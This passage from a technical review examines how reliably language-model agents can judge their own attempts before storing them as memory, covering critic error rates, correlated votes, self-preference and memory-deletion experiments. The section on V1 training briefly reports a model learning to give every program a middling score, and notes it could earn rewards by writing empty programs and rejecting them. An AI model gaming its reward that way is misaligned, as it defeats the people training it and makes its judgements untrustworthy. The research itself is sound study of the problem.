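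### When the store affects the next attempt

So far $p$ has been fixed. In a working agent it depends on the stored records, because good ones help later attempts and bad ones hurt them. The simple model below is an invented illustration, not a published result.

Let $q$ be the share of the store that is correct. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after retrieving a correct record and 30% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. Its overall success rate is then

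$$p = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

New records enter with the precision given by the formula above. In the long run, the store settles where new records are exactly as clean as the records already in it:

$$q = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

If the agent keeps every record, new records are correct at rate $p$, so $q = 0.3 + 0.4q$. This gives $q = 0.5$ and a success rate of 0.50.

Now add a critic with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$. Starting from a half-correct store, $p$ is 0.50 and the precision of new records is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. Once records of that quality fill the store, $p$ rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.64, or about 0.56, which raises precision to 0.69, and so on with smaller and smaller steps. To find the end point directly, substitute $q = (p - 0.3)/0.4$ into the equation for $q$, which gives

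$$0.4p^2 + 0.02p - 0.15 = 0,$$

and the positive solution is $p \approx 0.59$. For $f = 0.1$ the same steps give $0.8p^2 - 0.5p - 0.03 = 0$ and $p \approx 0.68$.

| Filter | Long-run correct share of store | Long-run success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50% | 0.50 |
| $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.5$ | 72% | 0.59 |
| $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$ | 95% | 0.68 |
| $t = 0.5$, $f = 0.9$ | 28% | 0.41 |

The best possible result is 0.70, when every record is correct. With a critic that accepts half of the wrong traces, the agent's result rises almost halfway from 0.50 to 0.70. Cutting false acceptances to 10% closes most of the remaining gap. In the last row, the critic accepts wrong traces more often than correct ones, and the agent does worse than with no filter.

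The model assumes that the critic's errors are independent of what is in the store, but in practice similar tasks share errors. If an agent has stored the false lesson "the orders page lists all orders", a critic that reads the same lesson will tend to approve the mistakes the lesson causes, which raises $f$ where the store is already wrong.

When errors are shared, an average success rate such as 0.59 might also describe hardly any actual store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write to a store from which nothing is deleted. In one set of 220 runs, 90% of the records were false at the start. Most stores ended up nearly clean or nearly all false, because models copied a false claim more readily when more of the retrieved records repeated it. Only 3.6% of the runs ended between those outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an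 even spread. An admission check based on consistency made matters worse by favouring the false majority. Retrieval was random in these runs, and when Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity instead, the share of stores that turned false changed by 50 points.

The illustration also gives all records equal influence. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses stores in which the agent scores each record itself. If wrong records have inflated scores, a system that ranks by score retrieves them more often. Even when the score doesn't affect retrieval, an agent that sees an inflated score may trust a wrong record too much.

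Deletion and repair can reduce the share of wrong entries. *RoMeRL* (2026) bounds this share in the long run for a store whose entries the agent can replace. If a correct entry turns wrong with probability at most $\gamma$ at each update, and a wrong one is corrected with probability at least $\lambda$, the long-run wrong share is at most $\gamma/(\gamma+\lambda)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the bound is 25%. Finally, the illustration assumes that the tasks stay the same. If the shop redesigns its orders page, a correct lesson can become false even if the critic never judges it again.

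Reuse through training has the same threshold but a different end point. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, using a checker that makes random mistakes. In their theory, the model's wrong answers disappear if $t$ exceeds $f$ and take over if $t$ is lower, and the size of the difference affects only the speed. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python code. Training applies the checker repeatedly to the model's new output, so even a slight bias towards right or wrong answers accumulates, whereas the filter for a text store judges each trace once. This result depends on the mistakes being random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic mistakes can delay learning, halt it early or make it collapse, and that the difference between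 $t$ and $f$ does not predict which will happen.

### The cost of strictness

By this formula, a critic that rejects nearly everything doubtful produces a more accurate store, since a low $f$ can raise precision even if $t$ also falls. If 60 of 100 attempts are correct, a lenient critic with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ admits 54 correct traces and 16 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. A strict critic with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$ admits 30 correct traces and 2 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. The strict critic needs 180 attempts to collect the same 54 correct traces.

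Wrongly rejecting good work does the most harm when the agent has no other attempt. Iyengar measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that a model judge scored above 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. With more attempts, stricter thresholds began to help. Wrongly rejecting a trace does less harm when the filter only decides which traces to store.

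Filtering also shifts the store towards easy tasks. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 100 at hard tasks with a 10% success rate. Even a perfect critic would admit 90 easy traces and 10 hard ones. *DART-Math* (2024) documents this shift in a set of maths solutions built by keeping only answers known to be right. More than half of the hardest questions were missing from the set, and the hardest level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, although it was the largest group in the original questions. Models could find a right answer to over 99% of problems in a related test set given enough attempts, so extra attempts on hard questions can correct the imbalance. With an imperfect critic, though, they also lead to more false acceptances.

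A critic that rejects some correct traces is more likely to eliminate rare solutions than common ones. If it accepts half of all correct traces, a method that appears in only one has an even chance of being lost, while a method that appears in ten will almost certainly be stored at least once. The critic may also mistake an unusual method for an error. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) finds that data a model generated for its own training has fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and less unusual text than the original data.

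### Asking the same critic again

A simple way to lower $f$ would be to ask the critic several times. If its errors were independent, a critic with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$ that had to approve each trace three times would accept 51% of correct traces and 6.4% of wrong ones, raising $t/f$ from 2 to 8.

But a critic that overlooks something once tends to overlook it again. In the extreme case it returns the same verdict every time, and three approvals carry no more information than one. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated votes are worth is

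$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled single judges repeatedly and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge barely moved, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

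Different models also share errors, though less strongly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel is worth 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agree.

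A majority vote can make a filter worse. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are deceptive, and the critic accepts each of these 75% of the time. It accepts each of the other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single verdict therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority over many votes accepts 60%, because it approves all of the deceptive answers and none of the others. If the critic always recognises 90% of the correct answers and never the remaining 10%, voting does not change $t$. At a success rate of 40%, voting then lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

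Iyengar then drew verdicts at random from eight real judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using nine verdicts instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was less common for most judges to accept the same wrong answer, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

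Asking the same critic more than once can help if many of its errors are random. In the Blocksworld experiments of Bohnet and colleagues, taking five votes from the same critic raised success on the larger puzzles from 79.7% to 84.6%, and taking two votes raised it to 84.5%. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes both had to approve, and part of the benefit may have come from this stricter rule. The Blocksworld critic also has the complete rules and starting position, so a second reading can catch a step that the first one missed. Repetition would not help in the orders example, because rereading would not reveal what is on the second page.

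## Can a model recognise errors in its own reasoning?

Models catch some of their own errors and miss others, depending largely on the kind of error. If a model writes 3 + 4 = 6, it can notice the mistake on a second reading because it knows the arithmetic. But if an agent gets a wrong total because it mistakenly believes that a shop's orders page lists every order, the total will still look right when it checks with the same belief. Researchers disagree about how far a model can critique its own reasoning under these conditions.

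### The generation-verification gap

The optimistic argument is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take many false starts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. If checking is also easier for a language model, it can write many solutions, most of them wrong, and still pick out the right ones.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. They had a model write 128 solutions to each problem and judge every one, then kept those it rated above a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

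$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{kept}} - J_{\text{all}}$$

Here $J_{\text{all}}$ is the accuracy of all solutions and $J_{\text{kept}}$ is the accuracy of those that pass. The gap is close to verifier gain, except that it weights each problem equally, while verifier gain pools all accepted solutions.

A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For a single problem, it is

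$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{J_{\text{kept}} - J_{\text{all}}}{1 - J_{\text{all}}}.$$

A filter that raises accuracy from 60% to 75% has a relative gap of 37.5%, because it gains 15 of the 40 percentage points between 60% and 100%.

The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series. On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of judging their own solutions. For larger models, the result depended on the method. When the model had to reason before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computing used for the model's initial training. This is the best evidence for the view that self-critique improves as models grow, although the absolute gap showed no such trend.

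The same experiments also suggest that combining different ways of judging a solution improves the results with little extra compute. A critic gains little from answering the same question repeatedly, as the previous section described. Song and colleagues instead judged each solution in three ways and kept only those that passed all three. For a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters (weights), each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and the three together gave 3.7.

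### The sceptical case

Jie Huang and colleagues state the sceptical position most bluntly in the title of their 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) explain why the Sudoku argument may not apply to language models. That argument concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs. If a language model works mainly by recalling text similar to the problem, checking is also recall, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier than solving.

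They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle from the previous section, and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but disguises the names of the objects and actions. GPT-4 judged and revised its solutions in the 15-round loop described in the previous section. In other versions of the loop, a sound verifier, meaning a program that never accepts a wrong solution, judged the solutions instead.

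| Problems solved | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, pass or fail only | Sound verifier, names first error | Sound verifier, 15 attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the success rate in three of the four domains, while a sound verifier raised it in all four. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues split self-critique into three tasks: deciding whether a solution is right (verification), explaining what is wrong with it (critique generation) and using that explanation to improve the solution (critique consideration).

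Unexpectedly, the self-critique loop did badly mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then replaced them with worse ones. In a separate test of the verification step, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones in the Game of 24, and 85% of correct solutions and 19% of wrong ones in Blocksworld. But it accepted only 4% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones in graph colouring, and 3% of correct solutions and 0.5% of wrong ones in Mystery Blocksworld.

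This fault would do less harm in a filter on stored reasoning. If the same rates held for GPT-4's own solutions, then by the odds formula in the previous section, filtering by its verdicts would have reduced the share of errors in a store in every domain except graph colouring. This includes the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld, where self-critique lowered the success rate, although the Mystery Blocksworld store would have stayed almost empty.

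The two versions of Blocksworld are the most direct evidence for the sceptics' view. A critic that followed the rules step by step would do equally well on both, because only the names differ. GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans in one version but only 3% in the other, so its checking must have relied heavily on familiar wording.

The written critiques were also unreliable. In graph colouring, GPT-4's critiques cited links that did not exist. When GPT-4 judged expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some immediately after calculating that they equalled 24.

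Better feedback usually made little difference to the next attempt. With a sound verifier, naming the first error helped a great deal only in Blocksworld. Elsewhere, repeating the question until the verifier accepted an answer worked about as well. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from many guesses and a reliable verifier.

These results are now largely out of date as a measure of ability, because Bohnet and colleagues later brought self-critique close to the level of a perfect checker on small Blocksworld puzzles (see the previous section). The earlier experiments still show that a task can be hard for a particular model to check even when it is easy to check in principle.

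### Judging its own work and the work of others

Neither experiment shows whether a model is worse at judging itself than at judging others. Lu and colleagues, whose definition of verifier gain the previous section used, studied this question with 37 openly available models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. The main comparisons used 21 post-trained models as critics. Each critic received a problem and a solution, reasoned about them, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

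Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged solutions from their own family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of wrong solutions than weaker models did when judging themselves or models in their own family, but a slightly smaller share when judging other families.

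Similarity between models may explain this. For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each pair's solutions were. A critic accepted wrong solutions more often the more similar it was to the solver, and across families verifier gain fell as similarity rose. This pattern also holds between different models, so a critic can be too lenient with a solution because it resembles what the critic would have written, even without recognising it as its own.

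Training for reasoning widened the difference between the gains from self-checking and the gains from checking other families' work. In both the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, post-trained models solved more problems than their base versions but accepted more of their own wrong solutions. They gained less from self-checking and more from checking other families' work.

However, this comparison probably overstates the handicap of judging oneself. When a strong model judges itself, every solution comes from a strong solver, whereas the solutions from other families include many by weaker ones. Weak solvers leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. Song and colleagues held the critic fixed and varied the solver, and found that the gap was smaller for better solvers. Part of the advantage of cross-family checking may therefore come from the solutions being weaker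 rather than from the critic's independence.

### Checking while solving

Strong reasoning models might also gain little from a second round of checking because they have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found such phrases in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

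An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 problems wrong, but fixes 30 of the mistakes while working. It submits 90 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones. If it then checks them, accepting all the correct solutions and rejecting one of the wrong ones, precision is 90 out of 99, or 90.9%. Verifier gain is less than one point, even though the model caught 31 of its 40 mistakes. A low gain from self-checking therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its errors. Either way, the filter does little to improve a store of reasoning, because the errors that reach it are those the model has already missed once.

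The keyword counts show only that the models wrote about checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most passages about checking had little influence on the final answer.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this more directly by inserting a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four models and letting them continue. On grade-school maths problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 almost never corrected the error in their reasoning, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after their reasoning had reached a wrong one. A small Qwen3 model corrected the error in its reasoning in 43% of cases and only in its final answer in another 20%.

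The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When their unaltered reasoning on the same kind of problem reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time (calculated from the paper's figures). This contrast fits the distinction between slips and false beliefs, but the problems also differed in difficulty. Phan and colleagues planted errors in problems that the models could mostly solve, whereas the models' own errors came from problems they had failed to solve. This difference would produce some of the contrast even if the models judged both kinds of error by the same standard.

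The study also suggests that models do not fully use their ability to recognise errors. Phan and colleagues compared a model's internal activity in runs where it silently recovered from a planted error with its activity in ordinary runs. They then added the average difference to the model's activity while it worked on other problems. On a set of maths solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, this raised the models' success at finding errors by about 5 points, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Adding the difference sometimes also made a model reject correct work, so its effect may partly have been to make the models stricter.

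### Preference for its own work

Self-preference is a critic's tendency to rate its own output more highly than the quality warrants, which can happen even when it overlooks no particular error. In a filter, it acts like a lower threshold for approval. If it raises the true acceptance rate from 80% to 90% and the false acceptance rate from 40% to 50%, the store receives more correct and more flawed reasoning, but the ratio of the two rates falls from 2 to 1.8, so a smaller share of the stored reasoning is correct.

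When Song and colleagues had models score their own maths solutions from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. High scores alone do not prove favouritism, since the same models might score other models' solutions just as highly. However, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models do favour their own outputs. They don't always do so, as *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites earlier work in which models chose the outputs of stronger models over their own.

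If a model inflates the scores of all its solutions by about the same amount, comparing two of them should cancel the inflation. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on such comparisons. A model writes up to 16 solutions to a problem, then reads them two at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. A decisive win counts for more than a narrow one, so 9 against 3 carries six times the weight of 7 against 6. After every solution has been compared a few times, the method mostly compares solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

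Comparing solutions worked better than scoring them one at a time. On a set of competitive programming problems, an open OpenAI model chose correctly 73.3% of the time when it compared solutions and 66.1% when it scored each one alone. In one case, a Qwen model gave 12 of its 16 programs a perfect score, although only four were correct, and chose one that was too slow. Comparing the programs side by side exposed the difference in speed. On real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3% by comparing its patches, 28.3% by scoring them separately and 26.3% by submitting the first one. It saw only the issue and the patches, and ran no code.

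However, ranking solutions is not enough to choose which ones to store, because even the best of 16 may be wrong. Two-thirds of the patches that Gemini ranked first failed.

### Training a model to judge itself

The experiments so far mostly tested models without further training. Several groups have since trained models to judge their own work, with considerable success, but all of their methods relied on some source of truth outside the model.

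Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with known answers. In one version, the model earned a reward for solving a problem. In the other, it wrote solutions, a program checked them against the reference answers, and the model earned a reward only for correctly judging which were right. Half of the solutions in each training batch were correct, so the model could not do well by approving everything.

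Training the models to judge solutions also helped them solve problems, though training them to solve did little for their ability to judge their own work. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was about the same after either kind of training. The smallest model scored 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve, while the largest scored 38.4% and 38.9%. After training to judge, the largest model also needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. The next table shows how often each model was right when it judged solutions by another model.

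| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The advantage of practice at judging over practice at solving shrinks from 16 points to less than one as the models grow, so its value for much larger models is uncertain. The benefit was also modest when the smallest model judged its own answers after this practice. Adding its verdicts to a majority vote over those answers raised accuracy by 0 to 3.4 points on four benchmarks, and the largest gain amounts to one more problem out of 30.

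The choice of training data may limit what such a critic learns. Chen and colleagues left out every problem that the model got wrong on all attempts, because these offered little useful signal. The critic is therefore not trained on the problems where a model is most likely to repeat a mistake with confidence.

Singh and colleagues combined both kinds of training in one model, which wrote programs and compared them. Test cases determined which programs were correct, and the model was rewarded for scoring a program only if the score was close to the correct one. Without that requirement, it learned to give every program a middling score to avoid being badly wrong. The comparisons also had to include at least one correct program, because otherwise the model could earn easy rewards by writing empty programs and rejecting them. On one programming benchmark, the model chose a correct program for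 53.9% of problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time.

Self-judgment can also improve without being rewarded. In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The agent wrote a plan before each attempt, then reviewed its own steps afterwards and flagged any that neither followed the plan nor helped with the task. Flagged steps received a small penalty. The main reward came from the environment and depended on whether the task succeeded, and the agent earned nothing for flagging steps accurately.

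Xue and colleagues tested the agent's flags by comparing them with GPT-5.5's. Agreement rose from 72.6% of steps before training to 90.1% after 50 rounds. Precision hardly changed, at 80.3% and 80.9%, so about one flag in five was still wrong by GPT-5.5's standard. The published figures imply that the agent became much better at telling bad steps from good ones, but also took fewer bad steps. Before training, it flagged 74% of the bad steps and about 30% of the good ones. Afterwards it flagged 89% and about 9%, while the share of bad steps fell from roughly 62% to 31%. As the previous section showed, a critic has to improve just to keep its precision steady when errors become rarer.

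The result measures agreement with another model, which may share some of the agent's mistakes. It also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at solving does not improve self-judgment. The discrepancy may be because an agent reviewing its steps can see how the environment responded to each one, whereas a model rereading a maths solution has only its own text. Xue and colleagues kept the penalty small, and making it ten times larger lowered the success rate on the shopping task from 73.4% to 61.8%.

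| Training method | Source of truth outside the model | What the model learns to judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Self-Verify* | Known answers to maths problems | Whether a solution is right |
| *V1* | Test cases for programs | Which of two programs is better, and whether each is right |
| *StraTA* | Success or failure of each task | Which steps of an attempt were unhelpful |

Developers need these outside signals only during training. A critic that has learned from problems with known answers can filter work on problems without them, where an agent most needs a filter. It is still unclear whether the skill carries over to very different tasks, because Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and Singh and colleagues trained only on programming.

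### Reliability by type of task

Self-critique works best when the critic can test a solution against rules it has been given. Across the nine benchmarks of Lu and colleagues, checking brought the largest gains on Sudoku, the logic puzzle 3SAT and two sets of maths problems. It helped less with matrix multiplication, because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

The critic needs some skill even when the rules are clear. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Smaller Qwen models gained essentially nothing, although several of them could improve their results in mathematics. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku.

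Factual questions are much harder to self-check. A model that doesn't know who won a match has no rule for checking its answer, and checking takes the same knowledge as answering. On 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every Qwen model they tested, including one that answered 41% correctly.

Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts that they cannot recall. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to confirm facts more slowly than the ability to produce them. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real events. It gave the correct score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013, but when given a score to check,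 it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

These findings are compatible with the near-zero gaps on trivia because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in the basketball test, while a filter has to judge wrong answers that the model itself found plausible. Greater reasoning effort did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 models became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, although Gemini 3 models became less biased towards acceptance.

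Models can also have trouble with facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Similarly, if a shop redesigned its orders page and an agent's model had learned both versions in training, its critic might approve a stored rule based on either version.

| Type of task | Evidence available to the critic | Reliability of self-critique |
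|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with complete rules | Every step can be tested against the rules | High for capable models with a detailed prompt, poor for small models or unfamiliar wording |
| Mathematics | Each calculation and inference | Useful for slips, but adds little when the model already checks as it works |
| Programming without running the code | The program's text | Better for choosing among several programs than for approving one |
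| Factual recall | The model's own memory | Close to useless for the model's own answers |
| Agent tasks with hidden information | What the agent happened to observe | Can catch visible warnings, such as "Page 1 of 2", but not facts the agent never saw |

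## How does self-judgement compare with external verification in agents that store experience?

In the most direct comparison so far, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents built a more useful store with external verification than with a language model's judgement. The study ran the same agents on the same tasks and changed only the rule for what to store. Every agent did best when the rule was a comparison with known answers. When a language model decided what to store, one agent did worse than if it had stored nothing new. In studies of web agents, however, newer agents have gained little from memory even when the judgements were correct.

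### Four rules for adding records

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One writes code to answer questions about hospital patients' electronic records. Another plans a car's path over the next few seconds. A third checks network traffic measurements for intrusions and names the type of attack, if any. The agents store whole attempts, not lessons. For each new task, they retrieve the most similar stored tasks and their recorded outputs to use as worked examples. The health-records agent uses four examples per task, the intrusion agent three and the driving agent one.

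Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the share each agent got right under each rule.

| Rule for adding an attempt | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add if a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add if it matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

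Xiong and colleagues call the last rule human evaluation, but they used known answers in place of a careful human checker. For driving, an attempt passed if the planned path stayed close enough to the correct one.

On health records, the model judge produced about two-thirds of the improvement that known answers did. On driving, the judge lowered success by 3.5 points compared with adding nothing, while known answers raised it by 10.4 points. The two driving stores were almost the same size, at 1,161 and 1,178 records, so size cannot explain the difference.

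The model judge differed between agents. For health records, Xiong and colleagues used the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. This agent is instructed to verify its answer carefully, so the signal is close to a self-critique filter in the strict sense. For driving and intrusion detection, they used a separate prompt to get a verdict from a language model. They do not name that model, so it is unclear whether it was the agent's own.

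The driving judge also used a looser standard than the final score. Under its prompt, the judge had to check whether the path generally headed for the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, and minimal forward movement was acceptable. The final score depended on how close the path came to the correct one. A car that crept safely forward could therefore satisfy the judge and still fail, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap without changing the model.

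The sizes of the finished stores show the minimum number of errors the judges let through. The health-records agent added 1,781 attempts but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added records were wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 24% for driving and about 26% for intrusion detection.

Surprisingly, a store with so many errors nearly doubled the health-records agent's success rate. One possible reason is that this agent reads four examples at a time. If 42% of the records are correct, the most these figures allow, and the four examples are independent, at least one is correct 89% of the time. The driving agent reads only one example and has nothing to compare it with.

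### How stored errors spread

Xiong and colleagues explain their results by what they call experience-following, which means that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. For the health-records agent, they measured task similarity by the meaning of the text and output similarity with a tool that detects copied code. In the stores that grew, the two measures rose together. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

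A control experiment on driving provides stronger evidence that agents copy than this correlation, which could also arise because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The agent retrieved the same tasks as before, but Xiong and colleagues replaced each recorded path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better with these error-free examples than with its own records, and the gap widened during the run when it added everything or only what the model judge approved. The gap widened through error propagation, in which a wrong path in the store leads to another wrong path, which is then stored too. When the researchers used known answers to decide what to add, the gap closed, and by the end of the run the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the error-free ones.

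The control also separates two effects of a filter: choosing which tasks the agent can draw on and keeping wrong outputs away from it. When every record held a correct output, the full store worked about as well as the smaller one the model judge had selected. The choice of tasks therefore mattered little here, and the filter helped by excluding errors.

Stored errors can do harm even if they never spread to new records. In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting examples and let it store nothing new. Its success rate dropped rapidly within the first 500 tasks. A filter on new records would not have helped, because the errors were in the starting examples.

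### Deleting records by their results

A store can also drop records that turn out to be unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that waits until the agent has retrieved a record several times, usually five, and then looks at how those later attempts went. It deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi_i \le \beta,$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts that used the record, $\Phi_i$ is the score that the judge gave attempt $i$, and $\beta$ is a threshold. For intrusion detection the threshold was 0.5. If the agent used a record in six attempts and the judge approved two of them, the average would be 0.33 and the record would go.

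The same judge decided what to add and what to delete. The table shows success rates before and after Xiong and colleagues introduced deletion.

| Agent | Known answers as judge | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | 38.9% → 42.7% | 31.4% → 32.0% |
| Driving | 50.9% → 51.8% | 37.0% → 34.0% |
| Intrusion detection | 63.3% → 67.7% | 60.7% → 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when attempts were judged against known answers. When a model was the judge, deletion lowered the intrusion agent's score by 7.6 points, leaving it well below the 60.3% it achieved when it added no new records. A bad judge lets wrong records in, and under this rule it can also delete good ones later because it misjudges the attempts that used them.

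Deletion guided by known answers improved performance even when the store already contained only correct attempts, so a correct record is not always useful. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but called for a different output. Checking the original attempt cannot identify such records, but the results of later attempts can if those results are judged reliably.

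A simpler rule deletes records that the agent rarely retrieves, without using a judge. It cut the model-judged health-records store from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered success by only one point.

### ReasoningBank's own judge

In ReasoningBank, the agent's own model judges each attempt and writes lessons from it. Ouyang and colleagues tested the agent on 684 WebArena tasks and found that it did better with this memory than without it.

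| Model | Without memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, ReasoningBank raised the share of resolved issues from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The web agent also finished its tasks in fewer steps. As a result, total token use rose by only 4.3% in a breakdown that included judging and writing lessons.

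The judge behind these gains, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled only 72.7% of its own attempts at shopping tasks correctly. To test how much these errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The agent's success rate was highest with perfect labels but varied little between 70% and 90% accuracy. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to errors by its judge.

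That conclusion may depend on ReasoningBank's design, which stores lessons whatever the verdict. In Xiong and colleagues' agents, the verdict determines whether a wrong output becomes an example to copy. ReasoningBank's lessons are also more general than whole outputs, and its agent can ignore them.

The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real judge may repeat the agent's own errors. If the shop's agent often stopped at the first page of orders, a simulated judge with 80% accuracy would still label most of those attempts failures. A judge that also treated the first page as the complete list would approve nearly all of them.

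### The same budget without memory

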